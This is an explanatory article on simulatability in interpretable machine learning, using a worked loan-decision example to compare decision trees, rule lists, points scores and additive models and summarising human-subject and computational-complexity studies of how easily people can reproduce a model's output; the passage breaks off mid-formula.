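# Models a person can reproduce: simulatability, naturally interpretable models and global surrogates

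## What it means for a person to reproduce a model

Simulatability is the degree to which a person can work out a model's output from its input, in reasonable time and without running the model. The term comes from interpretability research, the part of machine learning that tries to make models understandable to people, and it is about the strictest standard in that field. Someone who can work out the output for every possible input understands the model globally in the strict sense. A person can do this with a ten-line points score for credit risk, but not with a neural network that has billions of parameters.

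### Models and black boxes

A model, here, is a function that takes features and returns a prediction. Features are facts about a case in the form of numbers or categories, such as an income, an age or the brightness of a pixel. The prediction is either a label such as "approve" or a number such as the probability of default. A programmer picks the function's general form, say a weighted sum, and a learning algorithm sets the adjustable numbers in it, the parameters, so that the predictions match the known outcomes of past cases as well as they can. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes a learner as taking a table of n records with m features each, together with the n known answers, and returning a predictor b, whose prediction for a new record x is b(x). To test the predictor, developers count how often b(x) equals the true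 answer on records held back from training. Once training ends, the parameters usually stay fixed and the same input gives the same output, so it makes sense to ask whether a person could work out the output before seeing it.

A person can't reproduce a black box model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls a model a black box if its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or if a company owns it and keeps it secret. The paper's recurring example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, and which takes more than 130 factors as input. Publishing a model would end the secrecy but wouldn't make the model less complicated. Anyone can download the weights of an open neural network, but nobody can understand the model by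 reading them.

Global interpretability, as Guidotti and colleagues define it, means being able to follow a model's whole logic to every outcome it can produce, while local interpretability means knowing the reasons for one particular decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, relate this distinction to what people need the explanation for. An astronomer who asks which features govern galaxy formation needs global understanding, and so does an auditor looking for bias. An applicant whom a bank has turned down wants to know about her own application. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) extends local interpretability to cover one input and small deviations from it.

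Working out a model's output for any input takes global understanding, because a complicated model often behaves simply in a small neighbourhood and differently outside it. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, gives the example of a model that predicts house prices. Among houses of about 200 square metres, the predicted price may rise in nearly a straight line from 190 to 210, but the straight line may well fail between 150 and 250. An explanation can therefore be accurate and easy to follow for houses of one size but not work for houses of another. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, a popular method for explaining single predictions, acknowledges that features which matter near one case may not matter overall, and vice versa.

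### Lipton's three notions of transparency

By 2016, researchers were calling models interpretable without agreeing on what they meant. Lipton (2016) tried to sort out the meanings in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He divided transparency, an understanding of how a model works, into three notions that apply to the whole model, its parts and the algorithm that trains it.

Lipton applies simulatability to the model as a whole. To understand a model fully, a person should be able to take the input and the parameters, which she need not memorize, and work through every calculation that leads to the prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks human cognition is so limited that the disagreement can only span several orders of magnitude. That range is still wide, since a minute and a week differ by four orders of magnitude, and narrowing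 it takes experiments with people. Honegger guesses that a person of normal cognition could simulate a linear regression on two variables, or a decision tree two questions deep with four end points.

Decomposability is a weaker requirement. Each input, parameter and calculation must have a meaning that a person can state, even if the whole model is too large for a person to run. One node in a medical decision tree might represent all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150, and a weight in a linear model might represent the strength of association between a feature and the outcome. Because the requirement covers inputs, it rules out models that use anonymous or heavily processed features. Lipton also warns that these meanings can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators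 for old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Presumably frail people are both more likely to get the vaccine and more likely to catch flu, so the vaccine looks harmful if the model lacks those indicators. A person can therefore read the weight correctly and still be wrong to treat it as a fact about vaccines.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, training provably converges to a unique solution, even on unseen datasets, but Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. The textbook chapter *Scope of Interpretability* points out that algorithmic transparency requires knowledge of only the algorithm, not the data or the learned model. A person can therefore fully understand how a model is trained and still be unable to say what it will output for a new input.

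If simulatability depends on size, then no class of model is readable by nature, and Lipton draws exactly that conclusion. Linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because a deep enough tree or an unwieldy enough list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A little arithmetic bears him out. A network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output has eleven parameters. A person can run it with a pencil in a few minutes: eight multiplications, some additions, and a rule such as replacing negative numbers with zero. A linear model over 10,000 measurements takes 10,000 multiplications. Linear models also often need heavily engineered features before they can match deep networks, which costs them decomposability, while the networks tend to run on raw or lightly processed features that do mean something. (People, he adds, have none of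 the three forms of transparency.)

Lipton's three headings are still in use, with some change in meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of interpretable models, sorts its models under them and caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. However, it applies "algorithmic transparency" to models whose path from input to output is fully open, whereas Lipton used the term for a property of training. One of its examples is the nearest-neighbour method, which bases its prediction for a new case on the outcomes of the most similar stored cases. Anyone can understand that rule, but nobody can apply it by hand when there are 50,000 stored cases.

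### A loan tree

Suppose a small bank decides on loans with a decision tree that has three yes-or-no questions. Does the applicant earn at least $40,000 a year? If so, do her debt payments take more than 40% of her income? If she earns less than $40,000, has she made any late payments in the past two years? Every decision tree unrolls into if-then rules, one for each end point, and this one gives four:

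- income of $40,000 or more, debt payments of at most 40%: approve
- income of $40,000 or more, debt payments above 40%: refuse
- income below $40,000, no late payments: approve
- income below $40,000, one or more late payments: refuse

Suppose an applicant earns $52,000, spends 31% of it on debts and has made one late payment. A reader who has the rules can quickly work out that the answer is "approve" without running the model. She can also see that the late payment made no difference, and that it would make none for anyone with that income.

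Because she can see the whole model, she can find out things that no single decision would show her. For example, the tree refuses an applicant who earns $52,000, puts 45% of it towards debts and has never paid late. If the same applicant's income fell to $39,000, the same debt payments would take up 60% of it, and the tree would approve the application. No sensible bank wants that, and a reader can spot it because the tree has only four rules.

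If the tree grows to 300 questions, it has 301 rules, because a tree of yes-or-no questions has one more end point than it has questions. If the tree is balanced, any one applicant meets only eight or nine of the questions, so a reader with the whole tree on a large sheet of paper can still write down the right answer in a minute or two. Lipton noted that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the path from the top to an end point. He suggested that simulatability may come in two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. The 300-question tree does well on the second but badly on the first, since looking for more oddities like the pay cut means comparing rules with each other, and 301 rules make 45,150 pairs.

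The tree's shape also matters. In a lopsided tree, where each question either settles the case or leads to the next, an applicant may have to go through all 300 questions. Guidotti and colleagues mention a similar problem with ordered lists of rules, where different cases need different numbers of rules. They suggest that the average number of conditions a case goes through is a more accurate measure than the length of the list.

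### Procedure and principle

A reader can run the 300-question tree correctly without knowing why it works. People can also understand a procedure that they can't carry out, and *one way to think about ml transparency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this to object to Lipton's definition. Its example is Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to choose a move by playing out many possible continuations, partly at random, and favouring the moves that turned out well. Anybody can learn the principle in an hour. But the post argues that if a strong program of this kind were simulatable, a person could beat it by carrying out its procedure, and people can't do that. The strict definition would therefore exclude a program whose workings we understand well.

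The post's remedy is to separate "decision simulatability", where a person steps through the procedure and arrives at the same output, from "theory simulatability". To test theory simulatability, a person studies the algorithm for a few hours, hands back their notes, and then has to carry it out with only a pen and blank paper, however long that takes. Tree search passes this test, but a neural network fails because nobody can memorise the weights and there is no principle to remember in their place.

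Commenters raised three objections. The post assumes that a simulatable model can be no better than a human at its task, but one commenter replied that training might find a radically simple rule that nobody had thought of and anyone could follow. That seems right, since tree search fails Lipton's test because it takes too many steps, not because it is strong. Another commenter pointed out that a person with unlimited time and paper can execute any algorithm, including a neural network, so simulatable models differ from others only in whether the algorithm compresses into something short. A reply defending the post said that it means what a person could do in practice after some study, and that "practically simulatable" might have been a better name. The third objection was that a big decision tree fails the blank-sheet test as surely as a network does, since nobody remembers hundreds of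 questions in order. A reply in the post's defense agreed that large trees are much less interpretable than small ones.

Understanding how a program works is different from being able to predict what it will do. Someone who knows how tree search works knows what a game-playing program is searching for. That knowledge is useful, but it isn't enough for her to predict the program's next move, as Lipton's test requires.

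Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) formally define the ability to predict a model in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. Write f for the model, h for a person's mental model of it, and T and U for the translations that put inputs and outputs into her own terms. She can predict the model if U(f(x)) = h(T(x)) for every input x. That is, running the model and translating its output gives the same result as translating the input and applying her mental model. She must also be able to reason with h, so if she can reason only about linear functions, h has to be linear. Barbiero and colleagues consider this condition necessary but not sufficient, since a person might meet it and still not understand the model's internal behaviour. Checking it on every input is also infeasible, because even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 possible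 versions, or about 10^30.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Researchers therefore test people on samples of inputs. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and must state what the model will output. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who proposed the test, also give the person an explanation, which may be the model itself (such as the printed loan tree) or a separate account of a black box. Answers are judged against the model's output rather than the true outcome, so if the tree approves people who later default, "approve" is the correct response.

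That makes the test easy to get wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who knows everything about borrowers and nothing about the model can match it on 90% of cases by giving the correct answer each time. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, guarded against this by balancing the test between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong. They also tested people on different cases from the ones they had seen explained, because some explanations reveal the model's output. LIME's, for example, include the predicted probability.

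Counterfactual simulation starts from a case whose outcome the person already knows. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version, the person must say what would have to change for the model to give a different, desired output. Hase and Bansal reversed the task, so that the experimenter changes the input and the person predicts the new output. This is easier to run on a large scale than asking people to invent changes, and later work such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has kept this version. In the loan tree example, the reader has seen an applicant with an income of $52,000 and debts at 31% get approved, and must predict that the tree would refuse her if her debts rose to 45%. A person could answer such a question with purely local knowledge, knowing the debt limit for this applicant but nothing about how the tree treats anyone on a lower income.

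In research on language models, simulatability now concerns predicting a model's outputs rather than working through its calculations by hand. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses the word for the degree to which someone can correctly predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. It describes how researchers now replace that person with a second language model, because studies with people are hard to scale. These tests assess the explanation more than the model.

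### Two routes to a model that a person can run

Guidotti and colleagues describe both ways of getting such a model, which they call "transparent box design" and "black box model explanation". In transparent box design, developers train a naturally interpretable model, which makes the decisions itself and can be read as it is, like the loan tree. In black box model explanation, the black box still makes the decisions, and someone trains a global surrogate, a simple model meant to give the same outputs over the whole range of inputs. That person runs a set of records through the black box and fits the surrogate to the resulting outputs instead of the true answers.

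A surrogate needs separate scores for accuracy, which is how often its outputs agree with the true answers, and fidelity, which is how closely they agree with the black box's outputs. If a bank's neural network rejects an applicant who would have repaid, and the surrogate rejects her too, the surrogate's error lowers its accuracy but raises its fidelity.

People want a naturally interpretable model because the model they read is the one that produces the decisions, so a loan officer or a judge can check a decision by reproducing it. They want a surrogate when a black box is already in use, or predicts better than any simple model they have found, and they want to know roughly how it makes predictions across all cases.

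## How large a model a person can run

To run a model by hand, a person has to find the relevant part, carry out each step correctly and keep track of the intermediate results. The difficulty depends on the model's total size, how much of the model one input uses, whether the steps are comparisons or arithmetic, and how the model looks on the page.

### Size and path length

Most of a large tree is not used for any one prediction, as with the 300-question loan tree. Each level of a full tree has twice as many questions as the level above it, so a tree with ten levels has 1,023 questions and 1,024 end points, but the reader answers only ten questions to reach a prediction. An eleventh level would double the size of the tree but add only one question for the reader.

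A full tree of depth d has 2^d − 1 questions and paths of length d. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) treats 2^d − 1 as the most questions a person must read to understand the whole tree, and d as the most for one prediction. The paper limits its trees to depth six, which allows up to 63 nodes. Paths are often shorter than the tree's depth. In *ACT* (2025), which builds trees from yes-or-no questions in ordinary language, a prediction typically passes through about three nodes even when the tree is four levels deep.

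A linear model uses every feature with a nonzero weight in every prediction, so a person has to work through the entire model each time, rather than a single path as in a decision tree. The same is true of generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature.

Some researchers nevertheless want one measure of size for all kinds of model. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) proposes "decision complexity", which is the number of nodes in a tree (including end points), the total number of nodes across all trees in a forest, or the number of connections in a neural network. By this measure, the loan tree scores seven and the eleven-parameter network that a person can run with a pencil scores eight. These scores miss most of the difference in effort, because any applicant's path through the loan tree takes only two comparisons, while each of the network's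 eight connections requires a multiplication.

### Counting the operations in one prediction

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues measured the work of a prediction by counting the operations a computer performs when it runs a trained model on one input. Each question in a decision tree takes three operations: one to read a value from memory, one to check whether the node is an end point, and one to choose the branch.

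In the worked example, an input with a = −80 and b = 200 passes through five questions and takes 17 operations. Another input to the same tree, with a = −64 and b = 115, passes through ten questions and takes 32. Both totals equal 3d + 2 for a path of d questions, where the last two operations are presumably a final check and a final read at the end point. Only questions on the input's path count, so by this formula any input to the full tree of 1,023 questions, where every path has ten, would also require 32 operations.

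Slack and colleagues then tested whether the count predicts how well people do. They recruited 1,000 people through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and analysed the 930 who passed an addition check and said they had really tried. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum that a formula turns into a probability) and a small neural network, in random order. The researchers trained the models on synthetic data with two, three or five features named only by letters, so subject knowledge couldn't help.

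The tree appeared as a flow chart. For the logistic regression, people filled in a worksheet. They multiplied each input by its weight, added up the results and a constant, put the total into a formula that they could type into a search engine, and answered "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. The network had a similar worksheet with one page per layer. The paper's example network has only two inputs but takes 18 multiplications, while a logistic regression on two inputs takes two before the final formula.

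The researchers then changed one feature of the input and asked for the new output. People could still see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. Half of the correct answers were "yes", and the change altered the output half the time, so guessing gives 50% accuracy on either question. The table shows how many of the 930 people answered correctly.

| | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
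|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Changed input | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

Lucky guesses inflate these figures. If everyone who couldn't run the tree guessed, 77% correct answers would mean that only about 54% of people could run it. The same rough calculation gives 27% for the logistic regression, 20% for the network, and 7% for the network with a changed input, where accuracy doesn't differ significantly from chance. Someone who guessed on both questions would get both right a quarter of the time.

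The tree's lead over the other two models was statistically significant on both questions. The logistic regression did significantly better than the network on the changed input and on the combined score, but not on the original input, perhaps because the two worksheets looked so alike.

People took longer on models with more operations, and some spent over 30 minutes on a single network. With trees, accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose, but it showed no trend for the other two types of model. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models of more than about 100 operations. However, the only models that large in their study were networks, so the difficulty could come from the number of operations or from something else about networks.

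An operation count also gives easy and hard steps equal weight. For a computer, checking whether −85 is below −60 takes about as much work as multiplying −85 by −2.42, but a person can do the first at a glance and may need a calculator for the second. The researchers kept separate totals for arithmetic and true-or-false operations, but their arithmetic total includes reads from memory, so even a tree that requires no calculation has an arithmetic total above zero.

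### What slows readers down

Rule sets make it easier to vary one kind of complexity at a time. A rule set is a collection of if-then rules, and the reader looks for the one that fits the case. For *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues wrote rule sets by hand and recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 150 for each of six experiments. The rules matched imaginary aliens with meals or medicines, again so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Under a typical rule, dairy or vegetables suit an alien that is calm, or one that is grumpy on a rainy day.

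The experiments varied the number and length of the rules, how often the features of the case appeared in the rules, and how many new concepts the reader had to handle. A new concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in several rules, whether or not it has a name.

New concepts slowed people most, by about six seconds each. An extra rule added about one second, and an extra term in a rule's output added about two. Repeated terms had no significant effect. Designers of rule-learning algorithms had worked on keeping rules from overlapping, which mostly reduces repetition. Lage and colleagues conclude that designers should put more of that effort into limiting length and new concepts.

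People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions in full than when they used a name defined elsewhere on the page. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that readers may prefer to find the answer in one long line instead of looking in two places, though a familiar concept might have a different effect from one the reader has just learned. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier study of rule sets, also found that named concepts slowed readers.

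None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy, probably in large part because of how the experiments were designed. The researchers told people to put accuracy first and speed second, so difficulty mostly affected how long they took. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a longer account of the same experiments, reports that accuracy was much lower in pilot studies where people had to hurry. The researchers also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 recruits, and the longest rule set had ten rules. The result therefore holds for people who could already use short rule sets and had as much time as they liked. Experiments with apartment prices did find that people reproduce longer models less accurately.

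The two research groups got opposite results on changed inputs. In the rule-set experiments, questions about a change took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than plain simulation, and people got more of them wrong. In the study by Slack and colleagues, such questions took much less time than plain simulation. The results probably differ because Slack's participants had just run the model on the original input and could see their work, while participants in the rule-set experiments had to work out both cases from scratch.

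Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, separated the effect of a tree's path length from that of its total size. They asked 69 researchers, staff and students, most of them in computing, about small trees with 3 to 11 end points that sort animals into classes such as mammals and birds. When people had to classify an animal, a deeper end point slowed them significantly in 13 of 18 comparisons, but they still answered correctly 97.6% of the time. The number of end points mattered less for this task.

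When people rated how comprehensible whole trees were, the number of end points had a correlation of 0.97 with the average rating across the 11 trees. This fits Lipton's two subtypes of simulatability, for whole models and for single predictions. The hardest task in the survey was to find an unusual property of a class, such as a bird that can't fly, which means searching much of the tree. People got 73% of those questions right. Data-mining experts scored 89% and students 64%, although the two groups had been much closer on simple classification.

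Piltaver and colleagues also asked people which of two displays was easier to understand, on a scale from −3 to 3. People preferred a diagram to a plain-text version of the same tree by an average of 2.31 points, more than the 1.92 points by which they preferred a tree with 4 end points to one with 10. They preferred meaningful feature names to meaningless ones by 1.54 points. These ratings are opinions, not measurements of performance, but they suggest that a bad display can hinder a reader as much as more than doubling the size of the tree. Meaningful names and training may also help explain why people did so much better here than the crowd workers who had to follow trees about "a" and "b".

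The same logic can also be written as a decision table, which gives each combination of conditions its own column, with the outcome underneath, so that exactly one column applies to any case. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared such tables with binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions test a weighted sum of several features. Participants classified a case, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and decided whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded accuracy, speed and confidence, and the tables did best.

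All the participants were business students who had never used any of the formats, and the models had only two possible outcomes. Tables also grow quickly. A complete table needs at most eight columns for three yes-or-no conditions but may need 1,024 for ten, and the reader then has to search for the right one. Other comparisons have had different results. Piltaver and colleagues describe a survey by Allahyari and Lavesson in which 50 students found trees easier to understand than rules.

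There may be no single best measure of simplicity either. Lage, Slavin Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, included people in the training process and used their performance to choose among accurate models. The candidate measures of simplicity included the number of nodes and the average path length, and the results favoured different measures on different datasets.

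### Predicting a model without running it

All the experiments above showed participants the model, but in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) hid it. They showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without any information about the algorithm. Each person then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

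The researchers predicted that people would succeed if and only if the algorithm's underlying concept came easily to mind, formed a single idea, and meant the same to the person as it did in the algorithm's behaviour. People did best on the algorithms that met all three conditions, including some that used large language models, and scored close to chance on those that failed one or more. Some of the algorithms that failed a condition were very simple. Ordering a political feed by counting words from a list takes almost no computation, but if the list contains first-person pronouns, few readers will notice that pronouns determine the order.

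The third condition nearly restates the result, since a person who applies a concept exactly as the algorithm does will predict its output. The experiment is still a useful check on using operation counts to judge whether people can predict a model. A language model that sorts posts by whether they are about politics performs billions of operations, but people can predict most of its output because they can sort the posts themselves.

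People who predict a model's outputs from their own knowledge of the subject, as someone who knows about borrowers might predict the decisions of a bank's model, are not reproducing the model. They will go wrong where it makes a mistake or puts a cutoff in an odd place. The question-based trees in *ACT* raise a similar difficulty. Their paths are short, but the questions are prompts in ordinary language, so a person will follow the right path only if she answers each question as the system would.

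### How hard the questions are for a computer

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared classes of model by how hard it is for a computer, rather than a person, to answer certain questions about them. If the questions are harder to answer about networks than about trees, trees count as more interpretable. To simplify the mathematics, they used only yes-or-no features and outputs.

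The loan tree can illustrate the questions, with the applicant whom it approves despite one late payment.

- **Smallest change:** can changing at most k features alter the output? For this applicant one is enough, because the tree would refuse her if her debts passed the limit.
- **Smallest sufficient reason:** do some k features, or fewer, guarantee the output whatever the others are? Here two do, her income and her debts.
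- **Checking a reason:** does a particular set of features guarantee the output?
- **Counting:** if some features are fixed, how many of the possible cases does the model approve? With only the late payment fixed, the tree approves one case in four.

The next table gives the difficulty of each question in the worst case.

| | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
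| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which usually makes a problem manageable. Every known method for solving NP-complete and coNP-complete problems can take exponential time, although a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, as is a proposed counterexample for a coNP-complete one. Σ₂ᵖ is a level above NP, and theorists believe that #P, a class of counting problems, is harder still. These rankings depend on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

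To change a linear model's output by flipping as few features as possible, a computer ranks the features by how strongly each supports the current output and flips them in that order. Counting the inputs that produce a given output is easy in a decision tree because, with n binary features, an end point reached after d different questions covers 2^(n−d) of the 2^n possible inputs. In a linear model, this is as hard as counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding its weight limit.

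Trees come out ahead of neural networks on every question, which supports the common belief that they are more interpretable. Linear models beat networks on three questions and tie on counting, although a computer can approximate the count efficiently for a linear model but not for a network. Neither trees nor linear models are better overall, since trees are better for counting and linear models for finding the smallest sufficient reason. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, though, people clearly did better with trees than with linear models.

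Barceló and colleagues also found some support for the belief that shallow networks are more interpretable than deep ones. Using a finer scale of difficulty and some limits on the size of the weights, they proved that finding the smallest change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, assuming the levels of the scale are distinct. The proof doesn't show a difference in difficulty between networks with, say, 6 and 10 layers.

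These results don't measure simulatability directly. Running a network on one input is easy for a computer, because the work grows only in proportion to the number of connections. The hard questions involve many possible inputs at once. The results also describe how difficulty grows with model size, so the same questions can be easy for small models. A network with five yes-or-no features has only 32 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. Barceló and colleagues present their work as comparing a formal notion of interpretability with folk beliefs, and don't claim that their notion is the right definition.

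A person can run a model correctly and still misjudge why it gave its answer. Suppose a decision tree first checks whether an applicant owns a home and approves her if she does. If she doesn't, it checks whether she has a guarantor and approves her if she has one. An applicant with a guarantor and no home follows a path with two conditions, "no home" and "guarantor", but the guarantor alone would have been enough. In a longer tree of this kind, a path could have twenty conditions, nineteen of them irrelevant. *No silver bullet* (2023) argues from such cases that explanations read off a tree by eye can contain any amount of redundancy, and that even interpretable models need computed explanations.

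For trees, those take little computation to find. A computer can try dropping one condition at a time, leaving it out if the rest still guarantee the output, until no more can be removed. The resulting reason may not be the smallest one. Finding the smallest is the NP-complete problem in the table.

Barceló and colleagues studied questions about single predictions. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the method to whole models and finds that, for both trees and networks, the smallest set of features that determines every output is easier to find than the smallest set that determines one particular output. The global set is easier to find because each feature can be tested separately. A feature belongs in the set exactly when changing it alone alters the output for at least one input. For a single prediction, different combinations of features may determine the output, and a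 computer may have to search through them. In the loan tree, the global set contains all three features, while two are enough for the applicant above.

Forests of trees fall between single trees and networks. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that several kinds of explanation can be computed in polynomial time when a forest has few trees, but that having few models doesn't make this possible for ensembles of linear models. For a person, running a small forest mostly means repeating the work of running a single tree. With five trees of depth six, a person answers at most 30 questions for each input and then counts five votes.

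## Models simple enough to run by hand

A bank could run other kinds of models by hand besides a decision tree. We can illustrate them with the applicant from the loan tree, who earns $52,000 a year, spends 31% of it on debt payments and has made one late payment in the past two years. Each model uses those three facts differently to reach a decision, and some become too large for a person to run sooner than others.

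### Trees, rule lists and rule sets

A decision tree is either an end point, also called a leaf, or a question with a smaller tree under each answer. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, write the second kind as t(x) = s(x) · t_yes(x) + (1 − s(x)) · t_no(x), where s(x) is 1 if the answer to the first question is yes and 0 if it is no. The applicant earns at least $40,000, so s(x) is 1 and t_no(x) is multiplied by 0. Her debts are under the 40% limit, so the tree approves her.

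A rule list puts if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits the case decides it. This list gives the same answers as the loan tree:

1. If income is at least $40,000 and debt payments are above 40%, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if income is at least $40,000, approve.
3. Otherwise, if there are any late payments, refuse.
4. Otherwise, approve.

The first rule doesn't apply to the applicant but the second does, so she gets the loan. Because of the word "otherwise", the third rule applies only to people who earn less than $40,000, though on its own it seems to refuse anyone with a late payment.

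The rules in a rule set have no order. The bank might approve anyone who meets at least one of two rules, "income of at least $40,000 and debt payments of at most 40%" or "income below $40,000 and no late payments", and refuse everyone else. The applicant meets the first. A reader can understand each rule without the others. She can confirm an approval once she finds one matching rule, but she has to check every rule to confirm a refusal.

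Decision trees, rule lists and rule sets are closely related, as Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. A rule list is a tree that branches on one side only, and any tree can be rewritten as a rule list or rule set. All three suit data in which the effect of one fact depends on another, and they easily handle more than two outcomes. In a hospital's tree, for example, each leaf could correspond to a different treatment. A person can simulate any of these models when it is small. With hundreds of rules, the model is still decomposable because she can say what each rule means, but she can no longer keep track of how the rules work together.

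### Weighted sums and points scores

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the products to a constant b: s = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ. The model is sparse if most of the weights are zero, so that most features have no effect on s. Logistic regression turns s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s).

Suppose the bank estimates the risk of default from s = −2.0 − 0.03 × (income in thousands) + 0.04 × (debt percentage) + 0.7 × (late payments). For the applicant, income contributes −1.56, debts 1.24 and the late payment 0.7, so s is −1.62 and the risk is about 17%. If the bank approves anyone below 20%, she gets the loan. A loan officer who only needs the decision can skip the exponential, because the risk is below 20% exactly when s is below −1.39. The calculation takes a minute on paper with three features but an afternoon with 300, so a model that large is decomposable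 at best.

A points score is a linear model with yes-or-no features and small whole-number weights. The bank's might look like this:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Income below $40,000 | 2 |
| Debt payments above 40% of income | 3 |
| One or more late payments | 2 |

The bank refuses anyone with 4 points or more. The applicant has 2, so the bank approves her. Some scoring systems, known as risk scores, come with a table that converts each total into a probability.

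Under the loan tree, an applicant with high debts could get a loan by taking a pay cut. That can't happen with the points score, because a lower income never takes points away. Someone who earns $52,000, spends 45% of it on debts and has never paid late scores 3. If her income falls to $39,000, she scores 5 and the bank refuses her. But the points score counts late payments against everyone, while the tree counted them only against people on lower incomes. To get the old behaviour back, the bank would have to add an item for the combination of late payments and a lower income.

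Small whole-number weights also make it easy to see how changing an input would change the result. Rudin and colleagues illustrate this with a score that Ustun and colleagues built in 2016 to screen for obstructive sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 if the index is at least 40, and −6 for being female. Anyone with more than 1 point screens positive. If the weights were numbers such as 53.2, 41.1 and −61.8, few people could work out in their heads what would offset a new diagnosis of hypertension.

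A little arithmetic reduces the apnea score to two rules, one for men and one for women. A man screens positive if he is 60 or older, has hypertension or has a body mass index of at least 30. A woman screens positive if at least two of these are true: she is 60 or older, she has hypertension, her body mass index is at least 40. Someone who remembers these rules can predict the result for any patient without adding up points.

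### Additive models

In a linear model, every extra $1,000 of income has the same effect. In reality, the risk of default might fall steeply between $20,000 and $40,000 and hardly at all after that. A generalized additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability of default, and β₀ is a constant. The function g converts the expected outcome to a scale where contributions can be added. For probabilities, this is usually the scale used in logistic regression. Each f is a curve that a person can plot and read.

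Suppose the constant is −1.5. The applicant finds $52,000 on the income curve and reads −0.6. She reads −0.2 from the debt curve and 0.5 from the late-payment curve. With the constant, these add up to −1.8, which gives a risk of 14%. The model may also include pairwise terms, each a function of two features that a heat map can show. If the value for her income and debts on that map is 0.1, her total rises to −1.7 and her risk to 15%.

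A person can simulate an additive model with three curves on a sheet of paper, apart from reading errors. If each reading is off by up to 0.05, the total is off by at most 0.15, which matters only for applicants close to the cutoff. With 30 curves the error could reach 1.5, and 30 features also have 435 possible pairs. Additive models of that size are decomposable rather than simulatable. A doctor can study one curve and notice a problem, as happened with a pneumonia model that had learned a false pattern, but she won't add up 30 readings at the bedside.

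Two common ways to fit the curves are backfitting and boosting. Backfitting adjusts one curve at a time to explain what the others leave unexplained, and repeats this until the curves barely change. Boosting adds many tiny trees, each of which uses a single feature, then sums the trees for each feature into one curve shaped like a staircase. If there are only a few steps and their heights are whole numbers, the additive model is a points score. If every step goes up, the predicted risk never falls as the feature rises. Burkart and Huber (2020) recommend this constraint in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* to make the relationship easier to grasp.

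### Paying for complexity

A learning algorithm that only tries to avoid mistakes has no reason to keep a model small. To give it one, researchers charge for size. They look for the model f that minimises

(1/n) Σ Loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ × Complexity(f)

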